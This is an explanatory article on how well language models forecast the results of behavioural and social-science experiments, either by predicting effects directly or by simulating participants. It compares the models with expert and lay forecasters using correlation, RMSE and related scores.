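# Language models as forecasters of behavioural experiments, and the limits of simulating people

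## What is predicted, how a model predicts it, and how accuracy is scored

A behavioural experiment changes one thing in people's circumstances, such as a message they read or a price they face, and measures what they then say or do. Economists, psychologists and political scientists use such experiments to find out what works, but they are expensive and take months. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to predict the results with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from a vast body of text to continue any text they receive. Some researchers ask a model what an experiment will find. Others have the model fill in the questionnaire as a series of imagined participants, then analyse its answers as if people had given them.

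Both methods are fast and cost little to run. Their accuracy is harder to judge, partly because researchers score it in several ways, and the same forecasts can score perfectly on one measure and very badly on another.

### What an experiment measures

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a message makes people more willing to get a flu vaccination. It recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns half of them to read that most doctors get vaccinated every year. The other half, the control group, read a passage of the same length about the postal service. Everyone then answers yes or no when asked whether they will get vaccinated this winter. If 54% of the first group and 50% of the control group answer yes, the estimated treatment effect is 4 percentage points. Because the assignment was random, the groups differ in age, politics and health only by chance, and the message is the only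 systematic reason for the gap. Political scientists call this a "post-only" design because they measure the outcome only after the treatment. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes it as common.

The 4-point effect is an estimate, and another 2,000 adults would give a somewhat different figure. With groups of this size, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect, is about 2.2 points, so a true effect of 4 points will quite often come out as 2 or 6. Forecasts of the experiment have to be scored against this noisy estimate because nobody can observe the true effect.

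To compare experiments with different outcomes, such as a vaccination question and a wage, researchers usually divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers. If a yes/no question splits people evenly, the SD is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 4 points becomes 0.08 SD. Cohen's d is a common version of this standardised effect.

### Asking for the result, or simulating the participants

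For a direct forecast, the researcher gives the model a description of the planned study and asks it to predict the effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this with pre-registrations, the dated public study plans that researchers file before they have results. The model receives the protocol and a question that specifies, as far as the protocol allows, the intervention, outcome, population, time period and unit. It has no web search or other tools. It returns a best estimate and a set of quantiles. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the result four times in five. In the vaccination example, the reply might be 3 points, with a range from −1 to 7. Vivalt then converts the estimate to standard deviations and compares it with the effect reported in the finished paper. The model may have drawn on similar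 studies, theory or common knowledge about people, and the researcher cannot tell which from the number.

Simulation takes more steps. The researcher writes a profile, such as a 62-year-old retired nurse from Ohio with moderate political views, and instructs the model to answer as that person. The prompt then gives the stimulus (the message about doctors) and the question exactly as a human participant would see them, and the model answers yes or no. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of profiles, does the same with the postal passage in place of the message, and calculates the difference in the share of yes answers between the two conditions. No prompt mentions a treatment effect. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make predictions for an archive of 70 survey experiments.

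A model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same profile can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. Researchers therefore collect many answers, or read off the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer, which gives the split that endless runs would produce. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports a comparison by Nicole Meister and colleagues at Stanford, who found that these probabilities did not much resemble the spread of human answers. They came closer by asking the model to write out the answers of 30 people or to state the distribution in words.

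Simulation also permits something that no experiment on people can do. A person either reads the message before answering or does not, whereas a simulated participant can go through both conditions with no memory of the other. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the effect on simulated person i as

τᵢ = g(t = 1; xᵢ) − g(t = 0; xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the person's profile, t records whether the prompt contains the treatment, and g is the model's answer. The average of τᵢ over all profiles is the simulated treatment effect. This gets rid of the luck of who lands in which group. It does nothing about a model with a wrong picture of people: a million profiles will give a very precise estimate of the effect on the model.

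Some designs fall between the two routes. *Leveraging LLMs to Improve Experimental Design* (2025) gives the model a description of the experiment and one individual, and has it predict two numbers, that individual's outcome with the treatment and without it. The model forecasts outcomes for each person without role-playing as them.

A model can give different answers when it simulates people and when it is asked directly for the result, even though the same training lies behind both. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton ran simulated negotiations, bail hearings, job interviews and auctions, and also asked the model directly what the simulations would show. The direct answers got the signs of the effects right but were unreliable about their size. A finding about one method may therefore not hold for the other, so readers of a study on "what language models predict" need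 to check which method it used.

### How simulation began

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) used real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. The team turned each respondent's answers into a short first-person life story covering traits such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. Each story ended with "In 2016, I voted for", and the team recorded the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned to each candidate's name. They called the result a silicon sample. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so GPT-3 would simulate the wrong mix of people without these profiles. Because the profiles come from a representative survey, the model only has to predict how each kind of person votes.

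Donald Trump's simulated vote share in 2016 was close to the real one, at 43.2% against 47.7% among the real respondents. For 2020, an election after GPT-3's training data ended, it was 47.2% against 41.2%. Simulated votes in 2020 matched individual respondents' real votes for 97% of strong partisans but 53% of independents, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues showed that a model could reproduce who holds which opinion, but they tested no treatment, so they left open whether it could predict what would change those opinions.

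Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, moved on to experiments with simulated people, which they call *Homo silicus* after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. An economist gives the simulated person preferences and information, puts it in a situation and observes what it does. One of their experiments comes from a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, which asked people about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues varied the new price from $16 to $100 and the respondent's politics from socialist to libertarian, and collected 100 answers from GPT-4 for each of the 24 combinations. GPT-4 judged larger increases less fair, and objected less when simulating right-leaning respondents. In about half of the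 combinations all 100 answers were identical, which would not happen with a human sample.

The 1986 study could have been in GPT-4's training data, so Horton and colleagues reran the case in ten languages, with ten other goods and settings, and with ten versions written to break the pattern. The broad pattern held, although in translation the "liberal" agents' answers were slightly to the right of the moderates'. The researchers regard the method as closer to economic theory than to data, and as a cheap way to explore ideas that still need to be confirmed with people.

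Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) stated the rules most strictly, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. Their "Turing experiment" extends Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for one person, by requiring a model to reproduce a whole sample of participants. The inputs are the experimental conditions and details of the participants (in their case only a title and a surname, such as Ms. Huang), and the output is a written record of what each participant did. They also required that neither the procedure nor the model's training data contain earlier data from the same experiment, because the model might otherwise repeat them. They conceded that they could not enforce this on models that other people had trained, and that those models had almost certainly been trained on descriptions of the classic studies. For three of their four experiments they wrote new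 material: sentences for a grammar task, a scenario about obeying harmful orders, and general-knowledge questions. Such overlap between an experiment and the training data is now called contamination and has its own literature.

The results were mixed. In the simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the original. On general-knowledge questions, the newer models failed to simulate people because their answers were too accurate. For example, most simulated members of the public gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

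### Scoring a forecast

An advantage of forecasting experiments over most other uses of simulated people is that the forecast can eventually be checked against a result. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, illustrates the difference with polls. A forecast of how many ballots a candidate will receive can be compared with the count, but it is much less clear what would make an estimate of "public opinion", which surveys are supposed to measure, wrong. Recht is scornful of silicon samples as measurements but calls language models excellent at prediction.

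The most common score is the correlation, r, between the forecast effects and the measured ones. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when a plot of one against the other forms a rising straight line. Calculating r involves subtracting each series' average and dividing by its spread, so doubling every forecast or adding 3 points to each does not change r.

Sampling error pulls r down even for a flawless forecaster. Researchers correct for this with the reliability of the measured effects, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between treatments and not the luck of the sample:

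adjusted r = r / √reliability.

In a large set of experiments like the vaccination one, with true effects spread about as widely as 2, 4 and 6 points, the variance of the true effects is 2.7 and the sampling variance is 5.0, so the reliability is 2.7 / 7.7, or 0.35. Someone who knew every true effect would still reach a correlation of only about r = 0.59 with the measured effects, and dividing by √0.35 brings that back to 1. This correction is fair for estimating how well forecasts track the true effects, but the raw correlation is the better guide to how close they will come to the next published result. The adjusted correlation also depends on a good estimate of the reliability, and in a small or noisy set of studies it can exceed 1.

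The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (forecast − result)², and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is its square root, which is in the same units as the result, such as percentage points or standard deviations (SD). *Politicizing mask-wearing* applies the same squared difference, alongside the absolute difference, to forecasts made by people, so that models and humans can be compared on the same scale. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. In Vivalt's most recent set, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median absolute error of 0.053 SD, a mean absolute error of 0.098 SD, and an MSE of 0.021, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.15 SD. A few badly predicted papers account for much of the difference between the median error and the other two measures in SD.

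An MSE is hard to interpret without a baseline. Vivalt's simplest baseline is a forecaster who always predicts zero, which has an MSE of 0.040 on the same questions. Sampling error also inflates these figures, and Vivalt removes it by subtracting the squared standard error of each result. After this correction, on the questions where it was possible, Astra's MSE was 0.015 and the zero forecast's was 0.038.

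The crudest score is the share of correct signs, which is how often the forecast gets the direction of an effect right. It is easy to understand but can overstate a forecaster's skill. Researchers mostly test things they expect to work, and Vivalt's papers contain relatively few negative results once every outcome is arranged so that higher is better. A forecaster who always predicts an improvement will do well on such a collection.

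### Ranking and sizing

In a hypothetical example that ignores sampling error, three messages have true effects of 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a model forecasts 4, 8 and 12. The table compares that forecast with four others.

| Forecast for the three messages | Correlation | RMSE (points) | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12 (the model) | 1 | 4.3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0, 0, 0 (always zero) | undefined | 4.3 | none |
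| 2, 4, 6 (the model, halved) | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 4, 4, 4 (always the average) | undefined | 1.6 | 3 of 3 |
| 6, 4, 2 (order reversed) | −1 | 3.3 | 3 of 3 |

The model's errors are 2, 4 and 6 points. Their squares add up to 56, a third of that is 18.7, and the square root gives an RMSE of 4.3 points. The model's correlation is perfect, but its RMSE is no better than that of always predicting zero, which produces errors of the same size in the opposite direction. Even the forecast that puts the messages in reverse order has a lower RMSE, because its numbers are of the right magnitude.

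Halving the forecasts removes the error completely, but choosing that factor requires already knowing some of the results. Ranking interventions and estimating the size of their effects are therefore separate abilities. Ranking only requires predicting which message moves people more, while estimating effect sizes also requires predicting how far people move, which can't be worked out from the ranking.

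Predicted effects can be too large or too small. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that they were too large throughout, despite high correlations. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, they were too small. The researchers asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the click rates of rival news headlines, and its predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect. A correction learned on the first set of experiments would have made predictions for the second worse. Vivalt's direct forecasts needed much less correction. Lines of best fit between forecasts and results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for three recent models, where 1 would mean no rescaling was needed.

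Whether a model needs to predict the ranking of effects or their size depends on how the forecast will be used. An agency that can afford to test three of thirty messages needs the ranking. A team deciding how many people to recruit needs the size, and *Can large language models help predict results* lists this use first among its reasons for forecasting effects. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a team that relies on a model's prediction of 8 points when the true effect is 4 will recruit a quarter of the people it needs.

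A model can predict the change in an average correctly and still get the standardised effect wrong, because the standardised effect also depends on how much the answers vary. Suppose a message moves the average on a seven-point scale by 0.2. If real answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.13. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the same shift gives a standardised effect of 0.67. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) attributes the results of the general-purpose models it tested on 15 studies to this mechanism. Those models got the direction right for 79% to 83% of effects and reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.70, but their average error ranged from 0.8 to 3.9 SD. Chiron, the paper's own model, preserved more of the human spread and had an average error of 0.22 SD.

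Statistical realism is the degree to which simulated answers resemble those of real respondents in their averages, spreads and group differences. A simulation can be realistic in this sense and still estimate a treatment effect badly, because the effect is a difference between conditions, and errors in the answers can cancel or add up when one condition is subtracted from the other. If simulated participants overstate their willingness to be vaccinated by 10 points in both conditions, the estimated effect is still exact. If they are only 2 points too low in the control condition and 2 too high after the message, a true effect of 4 points is estimated as 8. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that choosing prompts for the realism of their answers can make the estimated effects less accurate.

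## How well people predict experiments

A claim that a model predicts experiments "better than experts" depends on how good the experts are, and until about ten years ago hardly anyone recorded experts' predictions before the results came in. Several large collections of such forecasts now exist. People are fairly good at predicting which interventions will have larger effects, at least when their forecasts are averaged. They are much worse at predicting the size of the effects, which they usually overestimate.

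### The Social Science Prediction Platform

Much of the evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post surveys asking people to forecast a study's results before they are known. Anyone with an account can respond. The studies have tested cash grants to small businesses in Iraq, teacher training in El Salvador and ways of raising voter turnout. A new survey typically gets about 50 responses, thanks to a paid panel of forecasters.

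In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025, revised April 2026), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP), posted between 2020 and 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects, so about 34,000 forecasts could be scored, according to *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025), a survey in which DellaVigna and Vivalt asked the platform's users to predict how accurate users' forecasts had been.

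On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects. Their average forecasts still predicted results quite well, so they would help a researcher choose between interventions. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. People who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters" with consistently good records. The motivated panel also did better than other users. Practice alone does not seem to explain this, because repeat forecasters in general had no such advantage.

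Confident forecasters were less accurate than unconfident ones. Vivalt (2025), announcing the paper, noted that most earlier research had found otherwise and attributed the result to some overconfident people whom the platform could follow across studies. Giving more weight to the most confident experts may therefore make a forecast worse.

DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts to offset forecasters' optimism and giving more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate. They propose using the adjusted forecasts to choose sample sizes.

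### Why the average forecast does so well

The platform's studies differ in almost every respect, so it is hard to tell what separates a good forecaster from a bad one. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had many people forecast a single experiment with precise results. Nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys, earning one point per pair. The experiment had 18 treatments of about 550 people each, with instructions that differed by essentially one paragraph. Some workers earned money for their points, some earned money for a charity, and others received only a comparison with their peers.

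DellaVigna and Pope contacted 314 economists and psychologists, of whom 208 completed all their forecasts. The experts saw the average scores for no pay, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points, and forecast the other 15. Their pooled forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and missed them by 5% of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8% on average, and the pooled forecast was more accurate than 96% of them.

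Academic rank, citations, field and previous work on the topic did not improve accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

The earlier example of three messages, with true effects of 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, can also show how an average can be more accurate than nearly all the forecasts in it. Suppose three people forecast the effects.

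| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Mean absolute error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2 | 4 | 6 | | |
| Ann | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 7 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| Carla | 1 | 6 | 12 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| Pooled forecast | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Each person makes one bad mistake, each about a different message, so averaging reduces the effect of each mistake. The average forecast also ranks the messages correctly, which only Carla managed alone. Yet two of the three people are closer than the average on message 1, and two are closer on message 3. DellaVigna and Pope likewise found that most experts did better than the average forecast in several treatments, but hardly any did better across all 15.

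For squared errors the gain follows from an identity:

average MSE of the individuals = MSE of the pooled forecast + average variance of the forecasts.

In the example, 11.8 = 4.0 + 7.8. The more people disagree, the more averaging helps. If all forecasters share a bias b and add independent errors with variance s², the expected squared error of n pooled forecasts is b² + s²/n. Going from one forecaster to five cuts the second term by four-fifths, which fits DellaVigna and Pope's finding that averaging only five experts brought a large improvement. Adding forecasters does not reduce b, so the pooled forecast in the table is still 2 points too high for every message. Asking one language model many times also achieves little. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97, so the runs shared most of their errors.

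DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from undergraduates, MBA students and 762 online workers. The online workers were much worse than the experts at predicting scores, mainly because they misjudged the general level of effort, but they ranked the treatments just as well. In every group, an individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one. Pooling forecasts raised this to 0.83 for the experts and 0.95 for the online workers.

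Past accuracy predicted forecasting performance better than credentials did. A forecaster's error on one simple question about pay predicted their errors on the others, especially outside the expert group. Using such measures, DellaVigna and Pope picked the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, who then outperformed the academic experts by 15% on forecasts not used in the selection. In this study, confidence tracked accuracy among doctoral students, MBA students and online workers, but it did not on the platform, so its value as a signal seems to depend on who is forecasting.

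### Predicting that nothing will happen

Forecasts can have a correlation of 0.77 with the results and still be far too large. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) compared predictions that 640 professionals made in five earlier studies, including the key-pressing experiment, with rules that need no expertise. For three of the studies, the rule was that the intervention has no effect.

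| Study | Average prediction | Average result | MSE, scientists | MSE, always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 nudges to make gym members exercise | 2.5 more visits a week | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| 22 text-message treatments promoting flu vaccination | 4.5 more vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| 126 trials by two US nudge units | 5.0 points | 1.6 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

Nudge units are teams that try to change behaviour through small adjustments, such as rewording a letter. Their trials are the broadest test of the three. Even forecasters who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 points.

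Bowen scored the scientists individually, and pooling their forecasts would have removed some of their error. But the pooled forecasts would probably still have done worse than always predicting zero. A pooled forecast's MSE cannot be lower than the square of its average bias, and Bowen's estimates of the bias put that minimum at 5.4 for the gym study, 5.8 for the text messages and 11.4 for the nudge units. All three are above the score for always predicting zero, although only slightly for the text messages, where the estimate of the bias is very imprecise.

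In the key-pressing experiment, the rule was a straight line through the three results the economists had seen, as if only the expected payment mattered. Individual economists had about the same MSE as this line. A version in which people work as hard for charity as for themselves had an MSE 31% lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. The economists' pooled forecast, however, probably beat both lines. It missed by roughly 100 points on average, while the better line had an RMSE of 186. These are different measures of error, but the gap is wide.

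Shrinking the forecasts, as DellaVigna and Vivalt advise, would have helped in all three intervention studies, but it was hard to know beforehand how much to shrink them. To match the average result, a researcher would have had to multiply the forecasts by 0.47 for the text messages, 0.32 for the nudge units and 0.07 for the gym.

Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the intervention and forget the work schedules, moods and weather that also affect whether someone goes to the gym. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters stayed too optimistic about a field trial even after learning that its pilot had found no effect. Forecasters sometimes misjudge the pattern of results as well as the size. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, a review of 104 papers with human forecasts, cite a study in which researchers handed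 in "lost" wallets around the world. Economists expected 69% of wallets to be returned when empty, 69% with $13 inside and 66% with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%, rising with the amount of money. Across the review, results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero.

Social scientists have also had trouble forecasting outside experiments. The UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments in 2020 and 2021 in which academics forecast social trends month by month and did no better, on average, than simple statistical methods such as historical averages.

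Past studies predict new results less well than one might expect. Vivalt took 47 combinations of an intervention and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and predicted each study's result from the average of the other studies on the same question. The mean absolute error was 0.18 SD. On the 2026 papers, predicting the average effect in the other papers gave an MSE of 0.035, which was only slightly better than always predicting zero and much worse than the best model. Both results come from simple rules, so they don't show how well human experts would have done on the same questions.

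### Which findings will replicate

Researchers have also asked people to predict whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that another team will find it again when they repeat the study. Many findings do not replicate. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports the result of the latest large project, which covered fields from economics to education.

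Some forecasting projects use surveys, and others use prediction markets, in which researchers trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates. A contract's price serves as the group's estimate of the probability of replication. Markets seem to predict modestly better than surveys. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) summarises forecasts that accompanied four large replication projects. Between 58% and 86% of the predictions were correct, with averages of 66% for surveys and 73% for markets. Evans and colleagues found that average survey answers correlated with the outcomes at 0.47 and market prices at 0.54.

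How impressive such percentages are depends on how many studies replicated. If a third did, someone who always predicted failure would be right two-thirds of the time. *Predicting replicability* (2021) warns that replication rates are hard to compare across projects because the projects chose their studies differently and had different chances of detecting a true effect.

Bowen's analysis of one of the four projects found that psychologists gave the average study a 54% chance of replicating, when the real chance was about 32%. Their Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.31. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. These results are worse than the success rates above, but the two are compatible because a percentage of correct calls ignores how far each probability is from the outcome, and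 because Bowen scored each psychologist separately. A regression that used only the size of the original effect scored 0.23, but Bowen fitted it to the replication results, which the psychologists did not have.

### What a model has to beat

A study that finds a model "better than experts" may have compared it with a typical individual expert, the experts' pooled forecast, laypeople or a simple rule. The key-pressing experiment has figures for all four.

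| Comparison | Error in predicted scores | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 8% of the average score | about 0.4 |
| 208 experts, pooled | 5% | 0.83 |
| One online worker | much larger than one expert's | about 0.4 |
| 762 online workers, pooled | not reported | 0.95 |
| Straight line through three known results | MSE equal to one expert's, or 31% lower | not reported |

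A model with an error of 6% would be better than the typical expert and worse than the experts' pooled forecast. The comparison with a typical expert is relevant to a city government that can consult only one professor. Someone who wants to know whether the model can add to what the profession already knows should compare it with the pooled forecast. If the model only has to rank treatments, a crowd of online workers may be the hardest benchmark to beat.

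Expert forecasts also depend on who the experts are and whether they tried. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), the researchers invited 71 people who had published on the game, and 6 took part. The other 47 academics came from the prediction platform's general pool. The study paid its 500 lay forecasters for accuracy but gave those 47 academics no direct incentive.

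Comparing forecasters with a simple rule, such as predicting no effect, shows when one beats another but is still inaccurate. A model that predicted one extra gym visit a week for each of the 53 nudges would have had a mean squared error of about 0.7. That is far below the behavioural scientists' 6.02, but more than twenty times the error from predicting no effect.

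## Models against human forecasters on finished experiments

The quickest way to compare a model's forecasts with people's is to use finished experiments, because the results are already available to check both. In these comparisons GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, ranks effects about as well as groups of people do but predicts their size less reliably. Most of those people were not experts.

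### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues built the largest archive of this kind and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. The archive contains 70 pre-registered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the archive is probably less biased towards successful ideas than a collection of journal articles would be.

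Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as simulated participants, using many wordings of the prompt, and averaged the resulting effects. A model's answers can shift with details of phrasing that would make no difference to a person, and repeating one prompt reproduces the same shift. Different wordings should shift the answers in different directions, so averaging over them works more like pooling the forecasts of several people. A fair comparison is therefore with a pooled human forecast, which the team used.

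Their human forecasters were 2,659 laypeople. The figures below come from the work's 2024 preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. The preprint used a slightly different archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, so the final figures may differ a little.

| | GPT-4 | Laypeople, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with results | 0.85 | 0.79 |
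| RMSE of the original forecasts | 10.9 points | 8.4 points |
| RMSE after rescaling | 5.3 points | 6.0 points |

GPT-4 tracked the pattern of effects better than the laypeople did, but its original forecasts were further from the results than theirs, mainly because it exaggerated the effects. The rescaling multiplied GPT-4's forecasts by 0.56, so a message that GPT-4 expected to move people by 10 points would typically have moved them by about 5.6. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the *Nature* version, likewise says the predicted effects were around twice the real ones.

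GPT-4's lead in the last row adds little to its lead in the first. After the best possible linear rescaling, the error depends only on the correlation and on how widely the results vary:

RMSE after rescaling = SD of the results × √(1 − r²).

The square root is 0.53 for a correlation of 0.85 and 0.61 for one of 0.79, so GPT-4's error should be about 14% lower than the laypeople's. In the preprint, it is 12% lower. Only the middle row tests whether the original forecasts were the right size, and the laypeople did better on that test.

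A researcher planning a new US survey experiment could still multiply a model's predictions by 0.56 and get a usable estimate. The factor would be a poor choice for other material. In Spotify's test on news headlines, the model's predictions were already too small, so multiplying them by 0.56 would have increased the error. The factor may also be out of date. Predictions from the recent models in Vivalt's study needed much less correction, but those models forecast the results of economics papers directly, so the difference could come from the method, the studies or the newer models.

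Combining GPT-4's forecasts with the laypeople's gave the most accurate predictions of all. That can happen even when one forecaster is better than the other, as long as they make different mistakes. If two sets of forecasts have the same spread and correlate with the results at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at ρ, their simple average correlates with the results at

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2ρ).

GPT-4's forecasts have a correlation of 0.85 with the results, and the laypeople's have 0.79. The average of the two beats GPT-4 alone whenever ρ, the correlation between the two sets of forecasts, is below about 0.86. If ρ were 0.7, the average would reach 0.89. For someone who wants the best forecast, a gain from averaging may matter more than which side won, because it means that the laypeople knew something about the results that GPT-4 missed.

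The preprint's abstract described GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters, while the *Nature* abstract says its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The later wording fits the evidence better, because GPT-4 had a larger raw error and its lead in correlation is less certain than it looks. The 476 effects come from only 70 experiments, and effects from the same experiment share a topic and often a control group. If each experiment counted as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 would be about 0.77 to 0.90, which includes the laypeople's 0.79. That assumption is deliberately harsh, but treating all 476 effects as independent would overstate the precision of the estimate.

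Ashokkumar and colleagues found high correlations with prominent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, as well as with GPT-4. This is useful for other researchers because predictions from a model like GPT-4 can become impossible to reproduce if the company changes or withdraws it.

### Differences between groups

An average effect can hide that a message works on some people and not on others, so Ashokkumar and colleagues also checked GPT-4's forecasts by demographic group. Bickley reports that the forecasts were generally accurate across groups, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. But GPT-4 was weak at predicting how the effect would differ between groups.

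These two findings are compatible. Suppose the vaccination message from the earlier example raises willingness by 5 points among Democrats and 3 points among Republicans, while a second message raises it by 10 and 12. If a model forecasts 4 points for both parties on the first message and 11 for both on the second, its forecasts will correlate almost perfectly with the results in each party without predicting which party responds more to either message.

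Some of the weakness may come from the experiments. In the vaccination example, the standard error of the overall effect was about 2.2 points. It doubles to 4.5 points for the difference between the effects in two equal halves of the sample. That is too much noise to reliably detect a real difference of 2 points between Democrats and Republicans, and even a perfect forecaster's predictions would correlate weakly with the measured differences. GPT-4 may therefore predict group differences better than the finding suggests, but the archive offers little support for using such a model to decide which message to send to which group.

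### From surveys to megastudies

The second archive contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions against the same outcome. The preprint included nine megastudies, with 346 effects. GPT-4's correlations were lower in this archive than in the main one. In the preprint, they were also lower for megastudies run in the field, where researchers record what people do in their ordinary lives, than for those run as surveys.

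Ranking the interventions in a megastudy, such as 50 text messages about the same vaccine, is harder than ranking treatments from experiments on different subjects, because the interventions resemble one another. Suppose a forecaster's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, the forecasts will correlate with the truth at 6/√(6² + 3²), or 0.89. If the true effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation falls to 2/√(2² + 3²), or 0.55, even though the forecaster's errors are no larger. A set of 70 experiments on different subjects contains some treatments that obviously do a lot and others that obviously do little, and telling these apart raises the correlation across the whole set.

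This cannot fully explain the gap between survey and field megastudies, since both compare similar interventions. In a survey, the outcome is an answer to a question, usually given moments after the participant reads the material, and language models also answer questions about text. In a field study, the outcome might be a gym visit weeks later, which depends on many things that a description of the intervention leaves out.

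The megastudies are also the only part of the work that compares GPT-4 with experts. Its correlations were comparable to those of the experts' pooled forecasts. Experts are the right kind of human benchmark, but they find these tasks hard. Bowen's analysis included two megastudies, on gym visits and flu vaccination, and in both the scientists' individual predictions were much less accurate than a forecast of zero. Similar correlations also don't show whether GPT-4's or the experts' forecasts were closer to the results.

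### One study with 119 researchers

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) directly compared models with experts on an experiment outside the megastudies, about how people judge men and women who get angry at work. Earlier research had found that anger makes men seem more competent and deserving of status but brings a backlash against women. To retest this, independent teams created 27 versions of the experiment, including videos, audio recordings and a graphic novel, and ran them with 7,665 participants in 23 countries.

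Participants saw a man or a woman respond to an incident at work either angrily or without anger. They then rated that person on competence, warmth, dominance, assertiveness, status and being "out of control". Each of the six ratings had four effects of anger, one for each combination of the rated person's gender and the participant's, making 24 in all. The 119 researchers had forecast all 24 in a survey that rewarded accuracy. Lippert and colleagues turned the survey into a single prompt asking for the 24 numbers and ran it 50 times each on GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The models forecast the effects directly, without simulating participants.

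They also recruited 226 people, mostly students, from a subject pool at the University of Auckland. They excluded three and analysed the other 223 in two groups. The table gives the participants' forecasts before they received any help. Errors are in squared units of Cohen's d.

| | Correlation, average individual or run | Correlation, pooled | MSE, average individual or run | MSE, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
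| 119 researchers | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, 50 runs | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, 43 valid runs | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Students, first group | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Students, second group | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

On average, a single GPT-4 run had a higher correlation than a single researcher and half the mean squared error. GPT-4's mean error was lower because it avoided very large errors. The median error was 0.09 for both, but the worst researcher had an error of 3.33, compared with 0.39 for the worst GPT-4 run. After pooling, GPT-4 had a slightly higher correlation, but the researchers had a slightly lower error.

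Averaging let the researchers catch up with GPT-4 because their forecasts disagreed more. As in the previous section, average error is the pooled error plus the disagreement between forecasts: 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 for the researchers and 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11 for GPT-4. Pooling still helped GPT-4 a good deal because its forecasts varied across 50 runs of the same prompt, whereas the repeated forecasts in Vivalt's later study were nearly identical. The gain from asking a model again evidently depends on the model and the task.

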